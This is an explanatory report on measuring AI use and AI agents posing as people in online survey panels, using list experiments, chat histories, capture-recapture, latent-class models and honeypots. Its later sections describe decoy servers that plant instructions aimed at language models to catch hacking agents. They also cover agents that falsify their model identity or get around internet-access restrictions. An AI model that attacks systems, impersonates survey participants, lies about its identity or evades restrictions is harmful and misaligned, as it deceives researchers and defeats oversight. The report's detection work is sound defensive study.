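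A higher estimate from a list experiment may also come from careless answers rather than greater honesty. People who pick a number at random will average 1.5 on a list of three statements and 2 on a list of four, a difference of 0.5, which affects the estimate as if half of them had used AI. If the true share were 11.3%, random answers from only 7.6% of workers would raise the estimate to 14.2%. Blair, Chou and Imai warn in *List Experiments with Measurement Error* (2019) that such errors are especially misleading when the sensitive trait is rare.

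Kuhn and Vivyan (2021), in *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice*, checked for this problem using official voting records from New Zealand and London. Their list experiments gave higher estimates of nonvoting than direct questions did, and the higher estimates were closer to the official figures. But the improvement came from errors among people who had voted, with no sign that nonvoters answered more honestly. The list experiments in effect counted 7.5% of voters in New Zealand and 7.9% in London as nonvoters, compared with 0.2% and 1.5% for the direct questions.

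A list experiment is unlikely to reveal agents, because an agent answering as an invented person could count only the statements that would be true of that person and leave out the one about AI. *Hidden Topics* (2026) proposes list experiments on AI models to find beliefs that they do not express when asked directly, but that is a different question from whether an agent posing as a person would count the statement about AI.

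### Matching chat histories to submissions

Sehgal and colleagues also obtained records of what some workers had done. In winter 2026, 767 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly donated their chat histories to an unrelated study. That summer, the researchers invited them to upload their Prolific submission records too. 425 did so, and 408 of them had usable data. Because they had donated their chats months earlier, they could not remove incriminating ones in response to the new request.

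The researchers looked for ChatGPT messages sent between the start and end of each Prolific study. They excluded studies lasting more than two hours and any outside the period that the worker's chat history covered. Of the remaining 712,930 submissions, 12,564 overlapped with at least one message. Using a language model, the researchers classified 7,100 submissions as ones where ChatGPT had supplied content that could answer part of the study. That is 1.0% of the 712,930, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 1.3%.

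The lead author read the exchanges from 100 of the overlapping submissions and agreed with the model on 88. Correcting the model's mistakes could not raise the 1.0% much, because the overlapping submissions were only 1.8% of the total. The records do not show whether the workers used the answers they received.

### Many users but few uses

Workers used ChatGPT on only 1.0% of submissions, but 68% of them had used it at least once. Both figures can be true because the workers had completed an average of about 1,750 studies each. Someone with a one-in-a-thousand chance of using ChatGPT on any given study would have an 83% chance of using it at least once in 1,750 studies. Only 13.5% of the workers used it on 2% or more of their submissions.

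The 21 heaviest users, the top 5%, made 64% of the assisted submissions, an average of about 217 each. The other 387 workers averaged about seven. The top 21 also took more studies than most, and the published figures imply that even they used ChatGPT on about one submission in 18. Without them, the overall share of assisted submissions would have been 0.4%.

Removing these workers would therefore remove most of the assistance, but approval ratings would not help find them. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. In studies that explicitly banned AI, they paid for all 60 assisted submissions with a recorded payment decision.

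The 68% is harder to reconcile with what workers said in the survey. About 63% of a follow-up sample from that survey used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68% of these weekly users had used it on a study, then at least 43% of all the workers surveyed would have done so, three times the list experiment's estimate. Some workers may have been dishonest even in the list experiment, but there are other possible reasons:

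- A worker who used ChatGPT seven times in 1,750 studies may have forgotten, and a list experiment cannot correct for forgetting.
- The donors were established ChatGPT users with long records on Prolific, so they had more opportunities than other workers.
- A single mistake by the language model is enough to count a worker as a user, so the 68% is more vulnerable to its errors than the 1.0%.

### What the donated records leave out

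The records cover only ChatGPT, but 312 of the 408 workers used another AI service more than once a month. If those workers used other services on studies as often as they used ChatGPT, the true share of assisted submissions would be nearly double. But the study included only weekly ChatGPT users, and workers who used ChatGPT more used it on a larger share of their studies. The share for Prolific as a whole could therefore be higher or lower than 1.0%.

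People who refused to donate may also differ from those who agreed. Among the earlier donors, workers who uploaded their Prolific records had used ChatGPT about as often as those who didn't. But only 767 of the 2,884 workers who qualified for the original study completed it and donated their chats. The rest may have had more to hide, or may have valued their privacy. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found such differences among users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters. The 237 who donated their chats were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves. The researchers adjusted for this with a Heckman selection model, which estimates who donates together with the outcome being studied. This requires information about the people who refused, and fraudsters are unlikely to give it truthfully.

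Refusals matter most for counting agents, because someone running several accounts with agents has a strong reason not to donate. Even if the 408 donors were a random sample of Prolific's workers and none had run an agent, the rule of three means that up to 0.7% of workers could still be running agents, and they might account for a much larger share of submissions. The published figures also do not separate requests to complete a whole study from other requests for help. Sehgal and colleagues cite the ten-platform audit for the prevalence of agents instead of their own data.

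### Why other studies find more AI use

Other published estimates are mostly much higher than 1.0%.

| Study | Participants and task | Method | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, July 2023 | Prolific workers summarising medical abstracts | Text classifier | 33–35% |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | Prolific workers, any past open-ended question | Self-report | 34% of people |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research*, May–July 2025 | Participants in three Prolific studies | Keystrokes | About 9% |
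| Xu and Malkin, July–August 2025 | Prolific participants in a survey on drones and privacy | Pasting and self-report | 0–8% |
| Xu and Malkin, July–August 2025 | MTurk participants in the same survey | Pasting and self-report | 84% |
| Sehgal and colleagues, December 2022–February 2026 | Weekly ChatGPT users on Prolific, all kinds of study | Chat histories | 1.0% of submissions |

Differences in task explain much of the variation on Prolific. Veselovsky and colleagues gave workers an abstract of about 400 words and asked for a summary of at least 100. They chose this task partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a language model. They also had summaries written before ChatGPT to train their classifier on. Their result is a good estimate for that task in 2023, but most Prolific studies do not resemble it.

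A rate of 30% on such tasks is compatible with 1% overall. Suppose that 2% of studies require a lot of writing, and that workers use AI on 30% of those and 0.4% of the rest. The overall share is then 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.4%, or 1.0%. In the donated records, too, assistance was more common in studies that took longer or paid more. The 712,930 submissions also include studies that workers abandoned or were screened out of, where they had little opportunity to use AI.

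AI use also depends on the conditions of the task. In the experiment with 720 workers, Veselovsky and colleagues cut estimated AI use from 27.6% to 15.9% by telling workers not to use it and showing the abstract as an image so that they could not copy the text. Xu and Malkin suspected AI use in 8% of responses to their basic survey on Prolific, 2% when the survey was twice as long, and none when they asked participants to avoid AI. Each group had only 50 people, so these differences could be due to chance. The 8% is four people and is compatible with a true rate of 2% to 19%.

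Some of the estimates may be too low because they rely on pasted or typed text. In the donated records, 53% of assisted submissions involved help with choices, ratings or exact answers. A worker who asks ChatGPT which option to choose can click that option without pasting anything.

The experiment planned in the AEA RCT Registry should also allow a more direct comparison of AI use between tasks, because each participant will answer questions about probability and their own beliefs, summarise text and label data, then report any AI use.

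Xu and Malkin gave participants on Prolific and MTurk the same survey, so task choice cannot explain the gap between the platforms in their results. The 1.0% from Prolific therefore cannot be applied to MTurk. The 84% also cannot be read as a share of agents, because they found no browser agents on either platform. Even if their inspection would have caught every agent, finding none among 150 Prolific participants and 100 MTurk participants is compatible with a prevalence of up to 2% on Prolific and 3% on MTurk.

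## Can the overlap between detectors reveal agents that all of them missed?

Ecologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake without catching them all. They catch some, mark them, put them back and fish again later. If a quarter of the second catch is marked, the marked fish are probably about a quarter of all the fish in the lake. This method, called capture-recapture, estimates a population's size from the overlap between two or more incomplete lists of its members. In a survey, each list would contain the agents that one check had flagged, and researchers would use the overlap to estimate how many agents every check had missed. The method doesn't need participants to cooperate, as chat histories and self-reports do, or a validation sample, as the Rogan-Gladen correction does.

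### From two lists to a total

Suppose check A flags 60 agents in a survey, check B flags 50, 20 agents are on both lists, and neither check flags any people. Check B caught 20 of the 60 agents on A's list, or one third. If it also caught one third of the agents that A missed, its 50 agents are one third of the total, so the survey has 150 agents.

In general, let n₁ and n₂ be the lengths of the two lists, m the number on both, and N the total. If B catches the same fraction of A's agents as of all agents, then m/n₁ = n₂/N, and therefore

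N = n₁n₂ / m = 60 × 50 / 20 = 150

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate.

| | B flagged | B did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flagged | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| A did not flag | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Total | 50 | 100 | 150 |

The two checks found 90 different agents between them, so the estimate implies that 60 more escaped both.

The formula tends to overestimate slightly in small samples, and it gives no estimate if the lists have no members in common. Chapman's correction adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, which gives 61 × 51 / 21 − 1, or 147. The standard error is about 20, so the approximate 95% interval is 109 to 186. The estimate is sensitive to the overlap, which is the smallest of the three counts. If the overlap had been 15 instead of 20, the estimate would have been 193.

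When checks flag few participants, one or two matches between them can greatly change the estimated number of agents. The browser check and the behavioural indicators in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* could supply two lists of flagged participants. But outside MTurk, the browser check flagged at most about four people in a typical sample of 400. If a second check also flagged four, Chapman's formula would estimate 24 agents in total with no overlap, about 12 with one match and about 7 with two.

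No published study appears to have used capture-recapture to count AI agents that pose as people. *Context Engineering* (2026) comes closest, using Chapman's formula to estimate the number of defects in work done with AI. One inspection found no defects and another found 12, so the formula gives (0 + 1) × (12 + 1) / (0 + 1) − 1 = 12. The estimate would have been 12 no matter how many defects both inspections had missed, because an inspection that finds nothing can't be used to estimate what share of defects the other one catches.

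### Lists that include people

Now suppose that each check also flags ten different people by mistake, with no one flagged by both. The lists grow to 70 and 60 while the overlap stays at 20, so the estimate rises from 150 to 210. The 20 false flags add 60 to the estimate because each one looks like an agent that the other check missed. If both checks had flagged the same ten people, the estimate would have fallen to 70 × 60 / 30, or 140.

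False flags inflate the estimate more when agents are rare. In a survey of 25 agents and 1,000 people, two checks that each catch 80% of agents and flag 2% of people will each flag about 20 agents and 20 people. If their errors are independent, both will flag about 16 of the same participants. The estimate is 40 × 40 / 16, or 100 agents, four times the true number. With no agents, each check would flag about 20 people and the average overlap would be 0.4, which gives 20 × 20 / 0.4 = 1,000. The formula would then be estimating the size of the whole sample, because both checks draw their flags from all of it.

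*A Penny for Your Prompts* looked for AI-assisted humans in a sample of 49 MTurk participants. Of these, 39 had pasted text suspiciously, 19 admitted using AI, and 17 did both, which gives a Lincoln-Petersen estimate of 44 AI users. But if the admissions had been random clicks, about 15 of the 19 would still have been among the suspicious pasters, and the estimate would have been 49. The observed overlap of 17 is too close to the 15 expected by chance for the estimate of 44 to mean much.

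Researchers therefore need to remove people from both lists before they compare them. This may introduce a different bias, because the agents that are easiest to confirm are probably also the easiest to detect.

### Agents that are hard or impossible to catch

Suppose next that the lists contain only agents, but half of all agents can evade both checks. The true number is 300. The estimate is still 150, because the other 150 agents are on neither list and do not affect the overlap. A larger survey would narrow the interval around the estimate without correcting this error.

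The estimate is also too low if some agents are merely harder to catch than others. In the next table, the two checks work independently within each group, and the totals are again 60, 50 and 20.

| | Agents | A flags | B flags | Both flag | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude agents | 30 | 24 | 20 | 16 | 2 |
| Careful agents | 270 | 36 | 30 | 4 | 208 |
| Total | 300 | 60 | 50 | 20 | 210 |

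The crude agents account for most of the overlap, which makes both checks seem to catch a larger share of agents than they do. Applying the formula to each group separately would give the right answers, 24 × 20 / 16 = 30 and 36 × 30 / 4 = 270. But the agents aren't labelled by group, so a researcher has only the combined data, which again give 150.

A real attack on a survey shows how large this error can be. *Using Epidemiological Test Diagnostics to Select Fraud Detection Methods* (Willard-Grace, 2026) describes a 2023 survey of California parents and other caregivers that offered a $30 gift card. After reviewing the responses by hand, the researchers judged 646 to be valid and 905 to be fraudulent submissions from bots. Of those 905, the survey software's reCAPTCHA score had caught 466 and its Fraud ID score had caught 609. At least one of the two had caught 675, so 400 were caught by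 both.

From these numbers, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 466 × 609 / 400, or about 709 fraudulent responses. This implies that about 34 got past both checks, but 230 actually did. Fraud ID caught 86% of the fraudulent responses that reCAPTCHA caught but only 48% of those reCAPTCHA missed. The error may be even larger, because the manual review could also have missed some fraud. The calculation excludes valid responses that the checks flagged, which a researcher could not have done without the manual review.

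Overlap can mislead in the other direction when each check catches a different kind of agent. The 360 agent runs in Rilla's survey can be used to test this because the true total is known. The hidden instruction and paste logging each caught either all or none of an agent's runs, so the published rates show how much these two checks overlap with other checks.

| Pair of checks | On each list | On both | Chapman estimate (truth: 360) |
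|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction and hidden box | 200 and 212 | 142 | 298 |
| Pasting and reCAPTCHA | 80 and 123 | 24 | 401 |
| Hidden instruction and reCAPTCHA | 200 and 123 | 19 | 1,245 |
| Pasting and hidden box | 80 and 212 | 7 | 2,156 |
| Hidden instruction and pasting | 200 and 80 | 0 | 16,280 |

Two of the pairs give estimates reasonably close to the true number, but a researcher who did not know that number could not tell which two they were. The usual advice is to combine checks that work on different principles, so that they do not all miss the same agents. That advice would favour the worst pair in the table, the hidden instruction and the paste log, because the first tests how software reads a page and the second records how it enters text. Cheng, Eck and Crawford (2019) note in *Estimating the size of a hidden finite set* that capture-recapture is common where random sampling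 is possible, but a check does not sample agents at random, because it catches the ones with a particular weakness.

The checks must also be designed to detect the same kind of account. *Bot, or not?* (2021) applied three methods of detecting automated accounts to 122,884 Twitter users and found that estimated prevalence depended strongly on the method. If one check catches scripted bots and another catches AI agents, a small overlap does not mean that either has missed many of its targets.

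### More than two captures

Platforms see the same accounts in many studies, so they could also count how often they flag each one. The statistician Anne Chao showed how to get a minimum for the number never flagged. If f₁ accounts have one flag and f₂ have two, the number with none is at least about

f₁² / (2f₂)

If flags arrive at random and every agent receives λ of them on average, then of N agents, about Ne^(−λ) will have no flags, Nλe^(−λ) will have one and Nλ²e^(−λ)/2 will have two. Squaring the number with one flag and dividing by twice the number with two gives Ne^(−λ), the number with none. If some agents are harder to catch than others, more agents will have no flags than this formula gives, so the result is a lower bound.

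If 100 accounts are flagged once and 25 are flagged twice, at least 100² / 50, or 200, agents should have escaped detection. This bound holds even if no check can catch some agents, but false flags invalidate it. A person is much more likely to be flagged by accident once than twice. If 40 of the 100 accounts flagged once belong to people, the bound falls to 60² / 50, or 72.

With three or more different checks, the analysis can allow for dependence between them. Two lists yield only three counts (A only, B only and both), and the Lincoln-Petersen estimate uses all three to estimate the total and the two catch rates, so none is left to test whether the checks are independent. Three lists yield seven counts. A log-linear model treats the logarithm of each expected count as a sum that includes a constant, a term for each list and, if needed, a term for each pair of lists that overlap more or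 less than independence predicts. The constant is the logarithm of the expected number of agents that every check missed.

In an appendix to *The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015) apply these models to data on 105 voles that ecologists caught over three nights. The estimated total number of voles depends heavily on the assumptions.

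| Assumption | Estimated voles |
|---|---|
| All voles are equally easy to catch, and so are all nights | 172 |
| The catch rate differs between nights | 170 |
| Some voles are easier to catch than others | 238 |
| Being caught once changes a vole's chance of being caught again | 122 |

Researchers can compare how well each model fits the seven counts, but those counts don't include the voles that nobody caught. Changes in behavior after detection may matter for agents, because an operator who learns that a check has flagged an account may change the software. Even a model that allows for dependence between every pair of lists must assume no further dependence among all three, and it will still miss agents that none of the checks can catch.

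Small samples are a problem here too. According to *Multiple Systems Estimation for Sparse Capture Data* (2019), when some lists do not overlap, the data may not determine a unique estimate or may give none at all. The paper concerns victims of human trafficking, whom police, charities and other bodies record on separate lists. An estimate of this kind was a key part of the government strategy that led to the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015. Researchers still disagree about the method. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2021) cites a 2019 article in which Whitehead and colleagues called it unreliable for this purpose, a response about "misunderstandings" of the method, and a reply to that response.

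### How many people work on MTurk

The best-known uses of capture-recapture on an online workforce concern MTurk, and the two main estimates differ more than tenfold. Stewart's team pooled records from seven laboratories, covering 33,408 workers and 114,460 completed sessions between January 2012 and March 2015. They treated each quarter as a new capture and used the Jolly-Seber model, which allows members to join and leave the population. They estimated that a typical laboratory could reach about 7,300 workers in any quarter, and all seven together about 11,800.

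They also had data from two large surveys that ran on MTurk at the same time in spring 2015. One had 9,950 participants and the other 3,014, and 1,839 workers took both. This overlap gives an estimate of about 16,300 workers, with a 95% interval of 15,912 to 16,717.

For *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018) posted a 30-second survey every 15 minutes for 28 months and let each worker take it once every 30 days. The survey drew 2,812 workers in April 2015 and 2,828 in June, including 593 who had also taken it in April. These counts give a Lincoln-Petersen estimate of 13,410 workers, close to Stewart's figures.

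However, the workers' participation over the full 28 months did not fit such a small population. Thousands of workers took the survey only once, and an unexpectedly large number took it almost every month. If about 12,000 workers had each had a 25% chance of taking it each month, very few would have taken it only once. The researchers therefore allowed each worker a different chance of taking part, drawn from a flexible curve called a beta distribution. Under that model, 78% of workers never took the survey, so the 39,461 who did imply a total of 178,800.

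Difallah and colleagues also derived how far unequal participation lowers the simple estimate. On average it comes out at

N / (1 + V/M²)

where M is the mean chance of taking part and V is the variance of that chance between workers. If workers' chances are spread evenly between zero and 100%, the estimate is 75% of the true number. If most workers hardly ever take part and a few do so constantly, it can be one twentieth.

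Stewart's team noticed that some workers were unusually active and repeated the analysis without those who appeared in ten or more quarters. The estimate for the seven laboratories rose only from 11,800 to 12,400. Difallah and colleagues object that the second analysis treats the remaining workers as equally likely to take part, which they were not.

The two studies also measured different populations. Stewart and colleagues estimated how many workers a laboratory could reach in one quarter, mostly through studies limited to US workers with high approval ratings. The 178,800 includes workers from any country who were on MTurk at any time in 28 months. Difallah's team estimated that half of workers leave within about 400 days. If the size of the workforce was stable, the total over 28 months would be roughly two and a half times the number on the platform at any one time, so about 72,000 of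 the 178,800 would have been there at once.

Difallah's evidence of unequal participation is strong, so 7,300 is much too low a count of everyone who might take part in a study. But the estimate of 178,800 depends on a mathematical curve to describe workers the survey never reached. Another model gave 125,000 to 130,000 from the same data, and Chao's method gave a minimum of 97,579. All these estimates are far outside the narrow interval from the two 2015 surveys, which accounted only for chance variation.

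Agents in a panel may vary just as much in how often they are detected. An account that takes surveys all day will appear on many more lists than one that an agent runs for an hour a month, so ordinary capture-recapture would mostly count the busy accounts.

### Accounts that are replaced

Turnover can also inflate the estimate. In the example with 150 agents, suppose that check B runs a month after check A and that new accounts have replaced 40% of the old ones by then. Only 36 of A's 60 agents remain. B catches a third of them, so the overlap is 12 instead of 20, and the estimate is 60 × 50 / 12 = 250. This is higher than both the 150 agents present at any one time and the 210 present in at least one of the two months. Multiplying the estimate by the share of accounts that survived, 60%, recovers the 150.

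Difallah's data show this effect, with the simple estimate rising as the gap between two samples grows. Their correction assumes that all workers are equally likely to leave, which would be a poor assumption if the platform bans the accounts it flags. If it banned all 60 agents on A's list before B ran, there would be no overlap. The simplest solution is to run both checks in the same survey and remove nobody until both have finished.

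### One operator, many accounts

An estimate of 150 agent accounts does not show how many operators run them. The interval of 109 to 186 may also be far too narrow. If the 20 accounts on both lists belong to two operators, each running the same software on all of their accounts, the overlap is closer to two independent observations than to 20.

Security researchers have dealt with the same problem for years. In *Fishing for phishes*, Weaver and Collins (2007) compared two lists of phishing sites, which imitate banks and other businesses to steal passwords. Because phishers can create many web addresses for one fraud, the researchers grouped sites that behaved alike into scams. They also counted the blocks of 256 neighbouring internet addresses that the sites used. Over 80 days, the two lists together captured about 40% of the scams but 80% of the blocks, perhaps partly because a block counted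 as found if a list included just one of its sites. Xu and Malkin used blocks of the same size to look for related MTurk accounts.

A botnet is a network of computers that malicious software has put under one operator's control. *Large Botnets May Not Be So Big After All* (Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues, 2007) found that some botnets had infected more than 100,000 machines in total but usually had only a few thousand online at once. Counting the machines' identity codes gave a total above 450,000, while counting internet addresses gave about 100,000. A platform that adds up every agent account it has ever found could similarly overstate how many are active.

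Internet addresses are poor labels for machines because providers often reassign them. *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses* (Böck, Levin and colleagues) reports that counting daily addresses overstated the size of one botnet, Torpig, by 36.5%. The paper's method uses records of how long each provider's customers keep an address. If a provider changes addresses every 24 hours, seven of its addresses in a week may represent a single machine. *Onions in the Crosshairs* (2017) applies capture-recapture to Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses. It estimates the number of visitors to a hidden website from the relays through which they enter the network, but several visitors may use the same relay, so a count of relays could be too low.

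Both problems arose with Conficker, a malicious program that appeared in 2008. By January 2009, published estimates of the number of infected machines ranged from 9 million to 15 million, often without a measure of uncertainty. *Hierarchical Models for Indirect Observation in Botnet Population Estimation* (Weaver, 2010) explains why simple capture-recapture was unsuitable. Infected machines came and went, some were much easier to observe than others, and researchers could see only addresses. A hundred infected machines in an office might share one address, while one home computer might use many addresses in turn.

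Weaver proposed to identify machines by their behaviour instead. A later version, Conficker-C, made every infected machine contact random internet addresses in search of others, at a rate that researchers could measure. An observer monitoring only 0.15% of all addresses would receive some of these contacts, and their number and timing would help to show how many machines shared an address. This worked because every machine ran the same malicious code. Agents that run the same software may also type and scroll in similar ways, which could help to link accounts, but two unrelated customers of one AI product would then look like a single operator.

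### Estimating the error rates at the same time

Capture-recapture uses only the participants whom at least one check flagged. Latent-class models also use those who passed every check, and they allow for checks that flag people by mistake. They assume that each participant belongs to one of two hidden classes, here agents and people, and estimate the size of each class and the checks' error rates. Hui and Walter worked out the conditions under which this is possible in 1980.

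Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, explain their rule by comparing the number of independent counts with the number of unknowns. Two checks can give a participant four results: fail both, fail only A, fail only B, or pass both. Since the total is fixed, a survey provides three independent counts. But there are five unknowns: the prevalence and each check's sensitivity and false-positive rate. If a second population has a different prevalence but the checks have the same error rates in both, it adds three counts and only one unknown, making six of each. Three checks in one population also work, because they provide seven independent counts for seven unknowns.

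In this invented example, platforms X and Y each have 1,000 participants, of whom 5% on X and 40% on Y are agents. Check A catches 80% of agents and flags 2% of people, and check B catches 60% of agents and flags 5% of people.

| Result | Platform X | Platform Y |
|---|---|---|
| Failed both checks | 25 | 193 |
| Failed A only | 34 | 139 |
| Failed B only | 53 | 77 |
| Passed both checks | 888 | 591 |

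The model can recover both prevalences and all four error rates from this table, apart from rounding, without any participants whose identity is known. It requires only the assumption that each check flags agents more often than people, which is needed to identify which class is the agents.

If neither check ever flags a person, the model gives the same answer as Lincoln-Petersen. For example, if one check flags 60 of 1,000 survey participants, the other flags 50, and 20 are flagged by both, the estimated prevalence is 15% and the estimated sensitivities are 40% and 33%. Like Lincoln-Petersen, the model cannot count agents that pass and fail the checks exactly as often as people do. If some of the participants counted as people were such agents, the table and the estimates would be the same.

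The classes could be careless and careful people instead of agents and people. Suppose neither platform has any agents, but 5% of the people on X and 40% of those on Y are careless. If careless people fail check A 80% of the time and check B 60% of the time, the table will be exactly the same, and the model's estimate of agent prevalence would be the share of careless people. MTurk and Prolific are therefore a less useful pair than they seem. Their failure rates differ greatly, as the method requires, but the people on them probably differ in carelessness too.

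The model also assumes that, within each class, failing one check does not make a participant more likely to fail the other. Lewis and Torgerson illustrate the effect of this assumption with 200 subjects who each took three medical tests. The estimated prevalence rose from 18.3% when all three tests were treated as independent to 36.2% when the model allowed for two of them tending to catch the same cases. Each such allowance adds an unknown, so it requires another test, another population or outside information about the error rates.

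Few studies have compared these models' estimates with known values. In one that Lewis and Torgerson cite, with 666 observations and three tests, the model estimated prevalence at 42% when it was 54%, and it overestimated the tests' accuracy. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applied the Hui-Walter method to pairs of machine classifiers. On breast-cancer data, the intervals for the error rates contained the correct values, but the true prevalence lay outside the interval in both populations. The method did better at estimating the shares of men and women with incomes above $50,000. The interval for men contained the true share, and the interval for women missed it by 0.7 percentage points.

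Running one check repeatedly does not provide the independent evidence that these models need, because an AI text detector that misjudges an answer once will probably misjudge it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) offers a latent-class model that allows for this correlation between repeated judgments by a language model.

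## What can decoy systems say about the number of agents?

Survey checks have to distinguish agents from people, who usually outnumber them. Security researchers avoid most of this problem with honeypots. A honeypot is a decoy system, typically a server that looks badly protected but holds nothing of value. It is built to attract and record automated visitors, and ordinary users have no reason to visit it. Hidden-instruction items in surveys apply the same idea to a page that people do visit.

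Decoys get visitors because automated programs constantly scan the internet for machines with known weaknesses. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, runs a network of decoys called MadPot and sees activity within about 90 seconds of starting a new one. The first attack follows within three minutes, according to Computer Weekly. A person browsing the web is very unlikely to find a new server that quickly.

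Nearly all of these visitors are scripted bots, however, so researchers who want to count AI agents have to find a few among millions of visits by simpler programs.

### Eight suspects in eight million attempts

In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) describe decoys designed for this purpose. They put decoy servers on ten internet addresses in various countries, gave the servers sensitive-looking names, and listed them on Shodan and Censys, search engines for machines connected to the internet. The text a visitor saw after connecting included requests addressed to a language model, such as an instruction to answer a simple question before continuing.

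A scripted bot cannot understand such a request, and a person needs several seconds to read it and type a reply. In laboratory tests, agents built on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds.

| Visitor | Follows the planted text | Replies within 1.7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | Often | Usually |
| Scripted bot | No | Usually |
| Person | Occasionally | No |

Both signs are needed because most scripted bots also reply within 1.7 seconds and a curious person might follow the planted text. One visitor followed the text but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and was probably human.

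In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight suspected agents. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, an account by one of the two researchers, reports that only one of the eight had also replied quickly enough to count as confirmed. The project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, shows that by December 2025 the decoys had recorded 16,629,593 attempts, 14 suspected agents and three confirmed ones.

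With so many attempts, a false-positive rate of one in a million would be enough to explain every suspected agent. Scripted bots are unlikely to answer a question correctly by accident, so people are the more likely source of false positives. But nobody had measured the error rates when the first results appeared.

The figure of 14 suspected agents counts attempts, which came from only seven addresses. Two of these addresses are close to each other and account for six of the attempts, so one operator may have used both.

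*Hunting for AI Hackers* calculates that agents made about 0.0001% of the attacks, and concludes that their use for mass hacking was at a very early stage. It compares this share with the first 2.5% of adopters in a standard theory of how technologies spread. But the 2.5% is a share of adopters, while the 0.0001% is a share of attempts, which scripted bots make in huge numbers. The busiest address on the dashboard made 156,368 attempts. If addresses made 1,000 attempts each on average, there would be about 16,600 addresses in total. The seven suspected addresses would then be 0.04% of the total, 500 times their share of attempts. This is still far below 2.5%, so counting addresses instead of attempts does not undermine the conclusion, but it might be undermined by agents that the decoys failed to recognise.

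### Identifying the model behind an attack

More recent decoys can also identify which model a visitor uses. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built traps that pose as working services and appear to hold something worth stealing, such as passwords. To get it, the agent has to complete steps that a real service might require, including naming its model and writing short explanations. Software then compares the writing with samples from known models. Another trap identifies the harness, the software that runs a model's commands and passes the results back to it. Harnesses differ in details such as how long they wait for a slow reply.

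The researchers tested 15 models and four harnesses. The name the agent gave was enough to identify the model in 84% to 90% of runs, depending on the trap. The agent's writing alone identified it in 36% to 54%, compared with about 7% for guessing. Accuracy rose to between 90% and 92% when the researchers used the name if it seemed valid and the writing if it didn't. In a separate test, the harness trap identified the right harness in 92% of runs.

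Agents can easily give a false name if their operators tell them to. When the researchers instructed six models to do so, the share of agents correctly identified by their declared name fell from 95% to 8%. The share identified by their writing fell only from 81% to 77%.

Every visitor in the experiments was an agent that the researchers had sent to attack the trap. The figures therefore measure how well the traps distinguish one agent from another. They don't give the traps' sensitivity for detecting agents or their false-positive rate, which is how often they would mistake a person or a scripted bot for an agent.

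A small deployment on the internet has recorded real attack attempts. In one of them, the traps identified DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, although the laboratory tests had included neither. Pasquini and colleagues describe such findings as sparse and do not give a count. The researchers had no writing samples from that model, so the traps presumably identified it by the name the agent gave.

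The name a visitor gives can be poor evidence that it uses AI. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes an operator who visited a group of decoys with a single script, from six addresses in six days. On each run the script gave between 43 and 473 false identities, including those of web crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity. The operator would have been counted as six visitors by address and as hundreds by identity, many of them apparently run by AI companies.

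### From detections to a number of agents

Even if every detection is correct, most agents may never visit the decoy, and it may not recognise all those that do. If each agent counts only once,

expected detections = agents active × chance of reaching the decoy × chance of being recognised there

Eight detections are therefore compatible with very different numbers of agents.

| Agents active | Chance of reaching the decoy | Chance of being recognised | Expected detections |
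|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 80% | 8 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 80% | 8 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 80% | 8 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 8% | 8 |

Chance variation in the count matters much less than uncertainty about the two probabilities, which can change the answer a hundredfold. A count of eight has a 95% interval of about 3.5 to 15.8 expected detections, or about 43 to 197 agents with the probabilities in the first row. The two probabilities can't be learned from a longer list of detections.

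Researchers can measure the chance of recognition by sending seeded agents, which they run themselves, to the decoy. The result will apply only to similar agents and may soon be out of date. *Hunting for AI Hackers* predicts that the planted text will need routine updates. In one test in *Say Shibboleth*, planted text asking agents to identify themselves obtained the right model name in none of 30 runs, while a required form field obtained it in 14 of 15.

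The chance of reaching a decoy is harder to measure, because seeded agents go wherever the researchers send them. It would be easy to calculate if agents chose their targets at random. The internet's older addressing system has about 4 billion addresses, so an agent that tried a million of them would have a 0.25% chance of finding one of ten decoys. Weaver's work on Conficker-C relied on random contacts, but AI agents have no common rule for choosing targets. Listing the decoys on Shodan and Censys also made them easier to find, by an unknown amount.

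### First appearances and trends

One reliable detection proves that a new kind of agent existed by the date of the detection, even if researchers know neither probability. Such agents may have existed for much longer, because a decoy can take a long time to encounter a rare kind of agent. If a decoy detects 8% of active agents every three months, and only five are active, the average wait for the first detection is seven and a half months.

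Other records can then reveal an earlier date. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examined records from a web security service that agents had used to get around restrictions on their internet access. It found activity from at least 6 March 2026, two months or more before previously reported incidents involving such agents, and weaker evidence of activity from November 2025. The agents left these traces in a real service that was useful to them, so a decoy might never have recorded them.

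Decoys can also measure changes in the number of agents without revealing the total. If both probabilities stay the same, twice as many agents will produce twice as many detections on average. Researchers should therefore keep the same decoys, addresses and planted text. Small counts still make the trend uncertain. A rise from 8 to 16 detections is compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the number of agents to a fivefold increase.

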